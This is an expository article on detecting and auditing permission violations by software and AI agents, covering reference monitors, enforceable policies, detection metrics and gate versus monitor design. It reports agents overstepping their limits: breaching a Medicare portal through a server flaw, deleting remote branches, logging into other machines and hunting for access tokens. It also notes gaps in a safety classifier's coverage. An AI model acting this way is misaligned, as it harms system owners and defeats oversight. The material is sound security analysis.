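# Detecting and auditing permission violations in software and AI agent systems

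## Permissions, violations and records: the basic terms

In computer security, a permission is a rule that sets which actions a user, program or AI agent may take on which resources, and under what conditions. A violation is an action that a permission did not allow, whether or not it was stopped or noticed. Organisations enforce permissions in two broad ways. They can check an action before it runs and refuse it if it is not allowed, or they can let actions run, record them, and search the records for violations.

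Both methods are decades old, and AI agents make them harder to apply. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with little human supervision. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". The Australian government opened an investigation, which will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

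### The parts of a permission

A permission has a subject (who acts), an action, a resource and a condition. Textbooks such as *Access Control Fundamentals* call the first three the subject, operation and object. The condition covers everything else that must be true, such as the time of day, a manager's approval or the purpose of the work. For agents, the purpose matters most. Infosecurity Magazine, a trade publication, argues that an agent's authority should match its current task and not simply the access it received at deployment, and that records should show any time or task limits in force when it acted.

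Suppose, for example, that an analyst at a finance ministry asks an agent to summarise the ministry's published spending data. The agent uses the analyst's credential, which is the password, key or token that a program presents to prove which account it acts for. The credential gives access to a file store that holds the published tables and some unpublished files, including a draft budget. The ministry's written policy lets analysts and their software read both kinds of file, but forbids anyone to send the unpublished ones outside the ministry.

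The analyst meant to let the agent (subject) read (action) the published tables (resource) while preparing this summary (condition), but nobody wrote that permission down. There is only a credential, a policy document and a one-line request, and they don't all set the same limits on the agent.

| What the agent might do | Credential | Written policy | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the published tables | Allows it | Allows it | Calls for it |
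| Read the draft budget in the same store | Allows it | Allows it | Does not call for it |
| Send the draft budget to an outside web service | No obstacle once the file is open | Forbids it | Does not call for it |
| Read published tables on another ministry's server, which needs a separate login | Refuses it | Allows it | Calls for it |

When the agent reads the draft budget, the file store accepts its credential and the policy doesn't forbid the read. But the analyst asked for a summary of *published* data, and figures from an unpublished draft may now end up in it. An agent's task scope is the set of limits that a request places on it, and these can be much narrower than what its credential technically allows. If task scope counts as one of the conditions of the agent's permission, opening the draft is a violation, even though every technical check passed.

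AI agents have gone beyond their assigned tasks in practice. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article about the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. OpenAI describes a model that noticed a missing resource and began logging in to other live machines belonging to its owner without a good reason. The model had technical access to these machines, but they were outside its task. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, which were outside both its access and its task, and those attempts failed. OpenAI rated the incident as low in severity.

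The instruction can also conflict with other text that the agent reads. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI told a model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only in Slack, the workplace messaging service. The model followed the benchmark's public instructions instead.

The last row of the table also has a real counterpart. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The agent in the Medicare incident went further. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. It had no private account or password, so unlike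 the ministry's agent, it held no credential that covered the files and gained access through a flaw in the server.

Task scope is the hardest of the three limits to define, because someone has to infer it from a request of a few words. Under Anthropic's strict rule, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The company still had to make exceptions, such as for installing software packages that a project already lists as requirements, since no user would think to approve each one. Chetan Arora of Monash University, whom The Indian Express interviewed about the 2026 incidents, sees the vagueness as a problem for oversight in general. A monitoring system, he said, "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and many organisations have never written that boundary down.

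### How an agent acts, and what it leaves behind

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers often call the ordinary program around it the harness, as does OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*. In the ministry case, the harness sends the model the analyst's request and a list of tools for reading files, searching folders and running commands. The model may first generate reasoning text about what to do next. It then generates a tool call, a structured request such as "read the file at this address". The harness carries out the request with the analyst's credential and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the model produces the summary.

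The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes the tool call as the point where model output becomes action, such as a search, a file edit, a database write or a payment. This makes the tool call a convenient place to check permissions, but a single call can start a script that performs a hundred operations. Anthropic's check is therefore meant to evaluate what the script would do as well as the command that launches it.

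A transcript is the stored sequence of instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results from an agent's run. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the agent's environment. For example, an agent can end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. The ministry's agent could likewise end by saying it used only published data, even though a tool call had returned the draft budget three steps earlier.

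A log is a record that a system writes of events as they happen. The ministry's file store might log the time, the account and the name of each file opened. The entry for the draft budget would look ordinary, because a valid account opened a file it was permitted to open. The analyst's request appears only in the transcript, so someone with just the log could not tell that the read fell outside the task. The transcript may also be incomplete, because it shows what passed between the model and the harness but not necessarily everything that a launched script did.

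### Gate, monitor, audit

A gate is a check that runs before an action and can stop it. In an agent, it runs after the model makes a tool call and before the harness executes that call. A gate that took account of the analyst's instruction could block a request to open the draft budget, so the contents would never reach the model.

In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second model, called a classifier, evaluates the more consequential tool calls before the harness runs them, in place of a human clicking "approve". The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls from the transcript. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool results because they could contain hostile instructions. This also removes some useful context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named,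 the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the default on several of the company's subscription plans.

A monitor examines actions, or records of them, and raises alerts, but does not by itself stop the action. Had the ministry relied on a monitor, the agent would have opened the draft, and an alert would later have reached a security officer, who would have had to decide how to respond. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, monitoring raised an alert about unusual data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. Infosecurity Magazine reports that staff contained the incident within an hour.

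An audit examines records after the fact to decide whether an agent or user respected its permissions. An audit brought the Medicare incident to light inside OpenAI. Information Age describes it as a retrospective review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A working gate prevents a violation, whereas a monitor or an audit can at best detect one after it is complete.

Product names don't reliably show whether a mechanism is a monitor or a gate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described a "per-action monitor" in which one AI system reviews another's proposed action before it runs, and pauses the work if the action looks harmful. This is a gate, because it can stop an action before it runs. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's newer safeguard follows the direction of a whole session instead of judging each action alone, and can pause the session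 if the model seems to be working around an instruction. It can only monitor steps that have already run, but it acts as a gate for the steps that a pause holds back.

### The reference monitor

The oldest and best-known design for a gate is the reference monitor. It comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which presented an expert panel's conclusions to the United States Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Guards, locks and encrypted lines keep outsiders away from a machine, but they don't stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. The defence therefore had to sit inside the machine, in whatever controls the running of programs, and confine each program to the data and programs that its user was entitled to reach.

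Anderson represented the entitlements as a matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a program, and each column for an object, such as a file or a device. The cell where they meet lists the subject's privileges over the object (read, write, execute). The reference monitor is the idea that every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device must first pass a check against this matrix. The hardware and software that perform the check must meet three requirements.

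The permission check must always run. The mechanism that performs it must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can change its results. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system as secure. Anderson reasoned that if the designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the last two requirements too.

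The report applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, so it acted as a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several successful break-ins had already shown that it could not protect itself.

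Another reason for insisting on verification was Anderson's view that attacking a system proved little about its security. Organisations at the time hired "tiger teams" to attack their own systems. Although a successful attack reveals a flaw, the system's security remains unknown after a failed one, because a better team might have got in.

The panel acknowledged that the concept presupposes that the system has identified each user correctly, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. There are also rules that no gate can enforce. For agents, the more immediate difficulty is in the matrix. Anderson aimed to limit a program to the authority of the user it runs for. The ministry's agent runs for the analyst, whose row contains "read" under the draft budget, so even a flawless reference monitor would let the agent open it.

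One remedy is to give the agent its own row, with access only to the published tables. This works well when a task corresponds to a set of files, but it does not help with a request like "clean up old branches", where the same command on the same kind of object is right or wrong depending on what the user meant.

Anthropic's classifier takes the user's meaning into account but falls well short of Anderson's requirements. It does not always run. Edits inside the project folder skip it, as do tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading. The ministry's agent could therefore open the draft budget with the ordinary file-reading tool, and the classifier would never receive the request. The classifier does better at resisting tampering, since the default rules block an agent from changing its own permission settings. It cannot be completely verified, because it is itself a large language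 model. The software developer Simon Willison objects to auto mode for a related reason. He argues that protections that rely on AI are non-deterministic, and he would rather run coding agents in a sandbox, which restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox comes much closer to what Anderson wanted, but it can enforce only the limits written into its configuration, and Anthropic complains that each new capability requires new configuration.

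## Why detecting a violation does not mean the permission held

Suppose the finance ministry runs two copies of its agent. One works in a sandbox from which it cannot reach the unpublished files. The other can open them, but a monitor examines everything it does and alerts a security officer whenever it opens one. Call one execution from start to finish a run. The permission *holds* for the sandboxed copy, meaning that none of its possible runs contains a violation. The other copy can violate the permission, but its violations are *detected*, meaning that every run containing one raises an alarm.

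Detecting a violation does not mean the permission held. If the second copy opens the draft budget every Monday and the officer receives an alert each time, the permission is still violated once a week, even though the monitor detects every violation.

A permission can also hold in a system that would not detect a violation. Showing this requires a definition of detection that covers more runs than the working system can produce. If it covered only those runs, "every run that contains a violation raises an alarm" would be true of the sandboxed copy even without a monitor, because none of its runs contains a violation. But people who install a monitor want to know what would happen if a violation did occur, for instance if someone had misconfigured the sandbox. Let S be the set of runs that the system can produce, and U a larger set that also includes the runs it would produce if its gates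 failed. The permission holds if no run in S contains a violation. Violations are detected if every run in U that contains one raises an alarm. A sound sandbox with no monitor meets the first condition and fails the second, so neither claim entails the other.

Real monitors also miss violations, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove a lack of violations. The Australian government's systems, for example, failed to detect the Medicare breach. A monitor's recall is the share of real violations it flags. Suppose three violations occur in a quarter, and the monitor catches or misses each one independently. With a recall of 90%, the chance of a quarter without alarms is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. With a recall of 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A quarter without alarms is therefore strong evidence against three violations in the first case and very weak evidence in the second.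 Without an estimate of recall, an organisation can't put a figure on how strong that evidence is. Recall is hard to estimate because doing so means counting violations that nobody found.

### What a gate can enforce

For some rules no gate will work, partly for mathematical reasons, so gates can't replace detection everywhere, even though they give a stronger guarantee. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only follows a running program and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way. Schneider calls the method "execution monitoring", but it is a gate because it stops actions before they happen.

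He treats a run as a sequence of steps and a policy as a test that a program's set of possible runs either passes or fails. The way the gate works limits which policies it can enforce. It has access only to the current run, so whether a run complies must not depend on other runs. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow a breach that a later step might repair, because the program might stop first. It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so every breach must be detectable by a definite point in the run.

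Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. Formally, let P be the set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some step i such that no continuation of its first i steps is in P. In symbols, σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ and τ is any continuation.

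"The agent may not open the draft budget" is a safety property, since a breach occurs at the step that opens the file. "Every user eventually gets access to the printer" is not a safety property, because however long a user has waited, they might get access at the next step. There is never a moment at which that rule has definitely failed, so a monitor can't detect a breach of it.

A gate of this kind can only rule out runs. In Schneider's example, a customer pays a shop for a service. A gate can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer has been served, but it can't make the seller serve anyone, and a seller that halts has broken no rule. More generally, ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a mechanism that allows no runs satisfies every safety property. The claim that a permission holds is therefore of little use unless the system can still do its job.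 Later researchers set two separate requirements for the mechanism. It must stop every run that breaks the policy (soundness) and leave alone every run that complies (transparency).

A gate can base its decisions on what a program has already done. Schneider describes a two-state machine that enforces the rule "no sending after reading a file". It starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state allows every action except sending, so the gate halts the program if it tries to send something. By tracking whether a file has been read, a gate could stop the ministry's agent from sending out the draft budget after opening it.

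But the gate enforces the rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending. Schneider warns that some ways may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run commands could email the figures, upload them, or put them in the address of a web page it requests. If the definition leaves out web requests, the draft can still get out even when the gate works as designed.

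For task scope, the definition would have to capture what the user meant. The gate has access to the user's request, which can count as the first step of the run. But in Anthropic's remote-branches case, what the user meant may have become clear only when the user objected, which is too late for a gate to block the action.

### Actions that a gate can observe but not stop

Schneider proved that every policy a gate can enforce is a safety property, but he also showed that a gate cannot enforce every safety property. His counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a breach becomes evident at a definite moment, yet a gate would have to stop time to prevent one. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a gate can enforce it, because halting the program also halts the count.

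In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory. They divide actions into those that a mechanism can control and those that it can only observe. Before each action, the mechanism checks whether the action would break the policy. If a controllable action would break it, the mechanism halts the system. If an action that is only observable would break it, the mechanism detects the violation but cannot prevent it. Most parts of a large system can only observe an administrator's decision to give someone a new role, just as they can only observe the tick of a clock.

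A rule can be enforceable even if it mentions events that the enforcement mechanism can't prevent. For example, a rule might forbid any login for three time units after a failure. A mechanism can't stop the failure or the clock, but it can refuse logins until the three time units have passed. By contrast, no mechanism can enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. It has to allow a request followed by three clock ticks without a delivery, because the delivery could still arrive in time. Since it can't stop the clock, it then has to allow a fourth tick, which violates the rule.

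A rule on deleting data has the same form. Suppose the ministry may keep a citizen's payment record for at most 30 days. The relevant events are storing the record, deleting it, and the passing of a day. After 30 days with no deletion, the ministry is still within the rule, since it could delete the record at once. If another day passes without deletion, it has broken the rule. No gate can stop a day from passing, and halting the ministry's software on day 30 makes matters worse, because the record stays on the disk and nothing will delete it.

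A monitor, however, can easily detect violations of this rule. With a calendar and a complete list of stored records, it can report every overdue record on day 31. Its recall can be 100% even if the permission is violated every week.

Basin and colleagues prove that a gate can enforce a policy exactly when every breach results from a controllable action, provided that a program can decide whether a partial run still complies and that a system that has done nothing yet counts as compliant. They also show that a computer can test in advance whether a policy is enforceable if a machine with a fixed number of states can express its rules, though the test may take a great deal of computation in the worst case. No general test exists for rules that need an unlimited stack of memory. An organisation could therefore sometimes check whether any gate could enforce a permission before promising that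 it will hold.

The obvious remedy for the payment record is a mechanism that can do more than halt a program. Ligatti and others, whose models Basin and colleagues discuss, described edit automata, which can also suppress one of the program's actions and let it continue, or insert an action of their own. An edit automaton could itself delete the record on day 30. It can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, for example by holding back a payment until the goods arrive and then releasing it.

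These powers depend on what the mechanism can reach. It cannot delete a backup copy at another company without the key to that company's storage. It also cannot quietly hold back a query to an outside server when the program needs the reply to continue. Whether an action can be controlled therefore depends on where the mechanism is placed. For example, the ministry's file store could refuse a read that Anthropic's classifier would never receive.

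Many systems use both enforcement and monitoring. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, a set of tutorial slides with the same title as Schneider's paper, Basin suggests defence in depth and accountability as possible reasons, then asks whether there is "something deeper". One simple reason is that some rules, such as the deletion rule, can be monitored but not enforced.

### Why one run cannot show an information leak

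The ministry may care more about whether anything in the draft budget reaches the summary's readers than about whether the agent opens the draft. A rule against such leaks is an information-flow policy, which limits what people can infer rather than which operations a program can perform. Suppose the agent reads both the published tables and the draft, then writes that health spending looks likely to rise. The published trend alone might support that sentence. To find out whether the draft contributed, one would have to know what the agent would have written if the draft's figures had been different and everything else the same. The transcript can't show this because it records only the actual run.

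Schneider points out that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the second variable takes in other possible runs. Whether a program satisfies an information-flow policy therefore depends on the whole set of its possible runs, so a gate that checks runs one at a time cannot enforce the policy exactly.

Blocking actions can therefore create a leak. Suppose the agent adds a footnote to half its summaries at random, so the footnote reveals nothing about the draft. A gate then starts blocking the footnote whenever the draft contains a spending cut. The agent could have produced all the remaining summaries without the gate, but a reader who sees a footnote can now infer that the draft contains no cut. This could not happen with a safety property, because removing runs cannot break one.

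Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that a gate can apply. One such rule is "no sending after reading a file." It prevents the draft's contents from leaking if the definition of sending is complete, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the draft. An agent that opened the draft by mistake could no longer send even an honest summary of the published tables.

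An auditor has more evidence than a gate because the run is over and the whole transcript is available. If an unpublished figure appears in a tool result and again in the summary, the auditor has good evidence of a leak, but if the draft only influenced the agent's choice of words, there may be no sign of it in the transcript. The auditor could rerun the agent with an altered draft and compare the summaries, but a language model's output varies from run to run, so it would take many reruns to separate the draft's influence from chance.

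### The case for letting people act first

Refusing a necessary action can do more damage than the violation the refusal was meant to prevent. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems rarely account for the risk of denying access. He imagines someone who arrives early with a deadline to meet, finds that a configuration change has stopped the printer from working, and can't find the administrator. This person shouldn't normally be able to edit the configuration file, but being refused that morning means missing the deadline. Zurko's *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)* records a grimmer story that Povey told at a workshop the same year, in which a patient dies on a stormy night, with the only bridge to the hospital down, because the system refuses the night staff information they can't normally open.

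Povey classes actions as legitimate, dangerous or questionable. The rules allow legitimate actions and forbid dangerous ones. Questionable actions need privileges the user doesn't normally have, but may be reasonable in the circumstances. Conventional systems refuse them. Under what Povey calls optimistic security, the system allows and records them, and an administrator decides afterwards whether they were justified. If they weren't, the administrator can reverse the damage, warn or punish the user, and withdraw the privilege.

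An attendee at the workshop asked whether this was just auditing. Povey replied that he still wanted some constraints, and his model imposes several. It builds on an earlier model by Clark and Wilson, in which users can change data only through procedures that keep it valid. In Povey's version, a procedure may leave the data in a bad state if a second procedure, called a compensating transaction, can restore it. The system must refuse to run any procedure that lacks one. It must also establish who the user is, check that they are authorised to run the procedure, and write enough to an append-only log to reconstruct and reverse the action. Povey's prototype for the Solaris operating system, called *tudo*, did this by intercepting programs' requests to the operating system and storing recovery information.

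Under Povey's proposal for optimistic security, the system checks that someone can undo an action before allowing it, and the decision on whether the action was proper comes later. Truly dangerous actions remain forbidden. The proposal is therefore weaker support for detection than it first appears.

The computer scientist Butler Lampson went further in a talk at Schneider's 60th birthday celebration. According to Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)*, he argued that 40 years of experience show that access control doesn't work, because "its job is to say 'No'". Retroactive security would deal only with what actually happened, which is far less than what might happen. This takes less effort, but it gives up the claim that a permission holds, because that claim covers all possible runs. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) is more moderate. It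 describes too little access as effectively a denial of service to people trying to do their jobs, and too much as an invitation to breaches.

Hospitals have tried the idea on a large scale. Many patient record systems have an emergency override, usually called "break the glass". According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026), a clinician can override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later.

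The override can become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of research on detecting misuse in hospital logs, cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the users, authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

That figure doesn't show that the staff were snooping, since the normal rules may have fitted their work badly. But Povey assumed that people would rarely need questionable actions, and the scheme depends on this because somebody has to review them. At five minutes for each of some 50,000 records, the review would take more than 4,000 hours. When overrides are this common, a reviewer is also more likely to miss an improper access, because it looks much like the proper ones.

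The hospital example has a further problem because the night staff needed to read data. A compensating transaction can restore data that somebody has changed, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to a nurse. This weakens Povey's view that his approach suited health care better than finance, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit of flexibility. The model he inherited from Clark and Wilson offered little protection for secrets because they designed it to keep commercial data correct, which they contrasted with the military aim of preventing disclosure.

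Emergency override in hospitals can still be justified without assuming that later review makes up for the violations. *What Should a Good Security Model Be?* (Bykova, 2004) summarises Povey's condition that the risk of failure, or the cost of recovery, must be low compared with the harm of lacking the privilege when it is needed. A breach of privacy is usually a smaller loss than a death, which is a reason to accept some violations.

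### When detection can stand in for prevention

Detection can substitute for prevention when somebody can reverse the harm, when the violation is noticed while there is still time to do so, and when someone is held accountable for the act. In the case of the agent that set out to delete branches on a remote server, if the server keeps deleted branches for 14 days, an administrator who notices on day 2 can restore them with little loss. By day 20, the same log and alert are useless for recovery. Whether a delay is short enough therefore depends on the action, and an average delay, such as those available from the 2026 incidents, means little without knowing how long each kind of harm remains reversible.

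Detecting a leak does not make the information secret again. Once the ministry's draft budget has reached an outside service, the ministry can ask for its deletion but cannot confirm that nobody copied it. A leaked password is slightly easier to deal with because the owner can change it, but this does nothing about whatever an intruder has already read. Money can compensate for a disclosure without undoing it. Bykova describes a proposal by the researcher Bob Blakley in which anyone who opens a medical record first pays a fixed sum to the patient. A doctor with a legitimate reason recovers the sum by adding it to the patient's bill. An intruder does not get it back, so the patient at least receives something for the lost privacy.

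This suggests that if the ministry can't put a gate at every step, it should put one at the first step that nobody can reverse, which is sending the figures out. A monitor may be enough when the agent reads the draft. The figures then enter the text that the model works from, but they haven't left the ministry, so a security officer who receives an alert can still end the session and discard the text.

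Blakley's fee also works as a deterrent, and deterrence is the main way detection can reduce the number of violations. A person who expects to gain 100 from a violation, and who would lose 1,000 if caught, has reason to hold back if they think the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. Deterrence therefore depends on the penalty, on recall, and on people knowing that someone examines the log. It also depends on the log identifying the right person, and the file store's log would record the analyst's name for a read she never requested.

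Bykova lists Povey's five requirements as constrained entry points, accountability, auditability, recoverability and deterrents. The case for recoverability is fairly clear for software. Povey suggested running an untrusted application under his scheme if the system could detect and reverse the application's changes to files, and Bykova mentions confining partly trusted software as a possible use. Neither claims that the threat of punishment would influence a program. Zurko writes that the approach assumes "a large population of benign cooperating users" and that the workshop discussed whether it could apply to a "hostile automaton", but she does not report an answer.

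## Classing outcomes as prevented, detected or undetected

An attempted violation is *prevented* if something stops it before it takes effect, *detected* if it completes and someone later recognises it, and *undetected* if it completes and nobody ever recognises it. Engineers and security companies have long used similar categories, but they count different things, so the percentages they report for the same category can differ considerably.

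Suppose the finance ministry now runs many agents, which attempt 1,000 violations in a year. Its gates stop 900 of them. Of the 100 that complete, 80 leave a record in the logs or transcripts. The monitor examines 60 of those 80 and flags 45 of the 60. A security officer confirms all 45, in 30 cases early enough to limit the harm. The ministry has prevented 900 violations and detected 45. The other 55 are undetected: 20 left no record, 20 left a record that the monitor never examined, and 15 left a record that the monitor examined but did not flag.

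A completed violation comes to light in this system only if it gets through all three stages, so the share detected is a product:

share detected = share recorded × share of those examined × share of those flagged = 80/100 × 60/80 × 45/60 = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45%

Each share covers only the violations that got through the previous stage, so the intermediate numbers cancel and leave 45/100. The formula gives a wrong answer with a share of anything else. For example, the monitor might examine 95% of all the ministry's records, most of them harmless, but only 75% of the records that contain violations. Using the 95% would put detection at 57% instead of 45%.

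Improving one stage also has a limited effect on overall detection. A monitor that flagged every violation it examined would raise detection only to 60%, because it would never receive the other 40% of violations.

| What the ministry might report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped or detected, out of all attempts | (900 + 45) / 1,000 | 94.5% |
| Violations flagged, out of those the monitor examined | 45 / 60 | 75% |
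| Violations detected, out of those completed | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Violations detected in time to limit harm, out of those completed | 30 / 100 | 30% |

All four figures are correct. The 94.5% mostly reflects the gates, and it depends on how many easy attempts there are. If the agents made another 9,000 attempts and the gates stopped them all, it would rise to 99.45%, with the same 55 violations undetected. The monitor's recall is 75% for violations in the material it receives and 45% for all completed violations. A developer choosing between two monitors would want the first figure, because it isolates how well a monitor judges that material. Someone who wants to know how likely a completed violation is to be detected needs the second.

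Unless someone had planted the violations as a test, the ministry would know about only the 900 blocked attempts (if its gates log them) and the 45 violations it detected. From those numbers, it would conclude that it prevents 95% of violations and detects all the rest.

### Detected and undetected failures in safety engineering

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too high. Engineers who follow it classify each failure of such a system as *safe* or *dangerous*, and as *detected* or *undetected*. A safe failure might close the valve unnecessarily and interrupt production, while a dangerous failure leaves the valve open when it should close. Either kind is detected if the system's automatic self-tests find it. A permission gate can also fail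 safely, by blocking permitted work, or dangerously, by letting violations through.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect. SICK's *Diagnostic coverage*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, defines it as a ratio of failure rates. If λDD is the rate of dangerous detected failures, λDU the rate of dangerous undetected ones, and λD their sum, then

DC = λDD / λD = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

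Substituting completed violations for dangerous failures gives the ministry a figure of 45/100. The calculation excludes the 900 blocked attempts, so a strong gate cannot inflate the figure for a weak monitor.

Schneider Electric's glossary entry *DC* quotes the standard's definition of diagnostic coverage as a "fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures". The formula only divides failures into those the tests find and those they miss, although the wording could suggest that the tests make failures rarer. A detected failure has still happened, and the reactor has no protection until someone repairs the system or shuts the reactor down.

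The standard's own arithmetic takes this into account. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out formulas for the probability that a protective system will be out of action when needed. For a system with no backup, and with a single figure R for the repair time, the formula comes to

PFD = λDU × (T/2 + R) + λDD × R

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand, and T is the time between proof tests, which are thorough manual inspections. An undetected failure lasts for T/2 on average plus the repair time, while a detected failure lasts only for the repair time.

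Suppose a system has 10 dangerous failures per million hours, a diagnostic coverage of 90%, a proof test every year (8,760 hours) and an eight-hour repair time. Undetected failures contribute about 0.0044 to the probability and detected ones about 0.00007. If repairs take 1,000 hours instead, detected failures contribute 0.009 and undetected ones 0.0054, and the total more than triples. Diagnostic coverage is still 90%, because it doesn't account for repair time. The ministry's figure of 45% has a similar limitation, since it includes the 15 violations that the security officer recognised too late to limit the harm.

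"Undetected" also has a weaker meaning in safety engineering than it does for permissions, because an undetected failure may still be found later. Process Industry Informer, a trade publication, explains that failures the automatic diagnostics miss may stay hidden until the next proof test. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) adds a third class, "residual", for the effect of incomplete proof tests.

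In the ministry example, the monitor corresponds to the automatic diagnostics, and a yearly audit corresponds to the proof test. If the audit found 25 of the 55 violations that the monitor missed, a safety engineer would still call all 55 undetected by the diagnostics. Under the definitions used for permissions, those 25 would become detected and the other 30 would remain undetected. An outcome can change class long after the event, so a count of undetected violations is hard to interpret without the date when counting stopped.

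Some of the standard's classes are based on assumptions instead of observations. According to Analog Devices' *I want it all high safety and availability part 2*, one of its equations assumes that half of all failures are safe and half are dangerous, and that diagnostic coverage is the same for both. The post says the second assumption is probably true in general but calls this "just a feeling". The calculations also treat failures as random events that occur at a constant rate, which is a poor model of an agent that finds one unmonitored route and uses it repeatedly.

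People who study faults in computer chips use different classes. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, turning a 0 into a 1. The error is *masked* if it makes no difference to the result, for instance because the program overwrites the bit before reading it. It is *detected* if a hardware or software check reports it, and *silent* if the program produces a wrong result without warning.

Permission violations can also fail by accident, which is similar to masking. For example, the ministry's agent might try to upload the draft budget to an outside server that happens to be down. No gate stopped the attempt, and the same attempt could succeed an hour later. If 400 of the ministry's 900 "prevented" violations had failed by accident, its gates would have stopped 500 of the 600 that could have succeeded, or 83% instead of 90%.

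### What tests of security products count

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tests commercial security products in a series called ATT&CK Evaluations. Its staff imitate known groups of attackers, step by step, on machines the products protect. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, which lists specific techniques under broader tactics, such as stealing passwords. MITRE carries out every action itself so, unlike the ministry, it knows exactly how many there were.

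According to Sophos, a security company that took part in the 2025 round, MITRE graded each small action, or sub-step. The top three grades require an alert. A "General" alert marks the activity as suspicious, a "Tactic" alert also identifies the attacker's aim, and a "Technique" alert identifies the method. MITRE calls these three grades together analytic coverage. "None" means the action succeeded without an alert, and "Not Assessed" means the test did not take place, for example because of a technical limitation.

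Earlier rounds also had a grade called "Telemetry". *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), an analysis of those rounds, explains that it covered events that a product recorded without judging them malicious. The paper also describes a measure called visibility, which counted every step with at least telemetry. "None" had a narrower meaning in those rounds. Cynet, another security company, defines it as cases where the product presented no data about the action.

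Under the older grades, 45 of the ministry's 100 completed violations would have alerts, 35 would have only telemetry and 20 would have neither, so the ministry could report 80% visibility. Under the 2025 grades, 45 would have alerts and 55 would be graded "None". The newer scheme makes it harder to present a stored but unread record as a success. It also loses some useful information, because an audit could still find the 35 violations with records but probably not the 20 without them.

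The older scheme recorded blocking as a note on a detection rather than as a separate outcome. MITRE (2025) says its latest round put more emphasis on whether products block attackers and contain threats in real time, and on alerts that give security staff enough context to act.

Vendors' headline results need careful reading because they may come from a second attempt, which customers don't get in a real intrusion. Sophos advertises "100% detection" because its product raised alerts for all 90 sub-steps, 86 of them at the Technique level. According to a footnote, this result comes from the "Configuration Change" run, for which MITRE lets vendors adjust their products and try again. Cynet calls configuration changes and delayed detections a "huge caveat" to MITRE's results.

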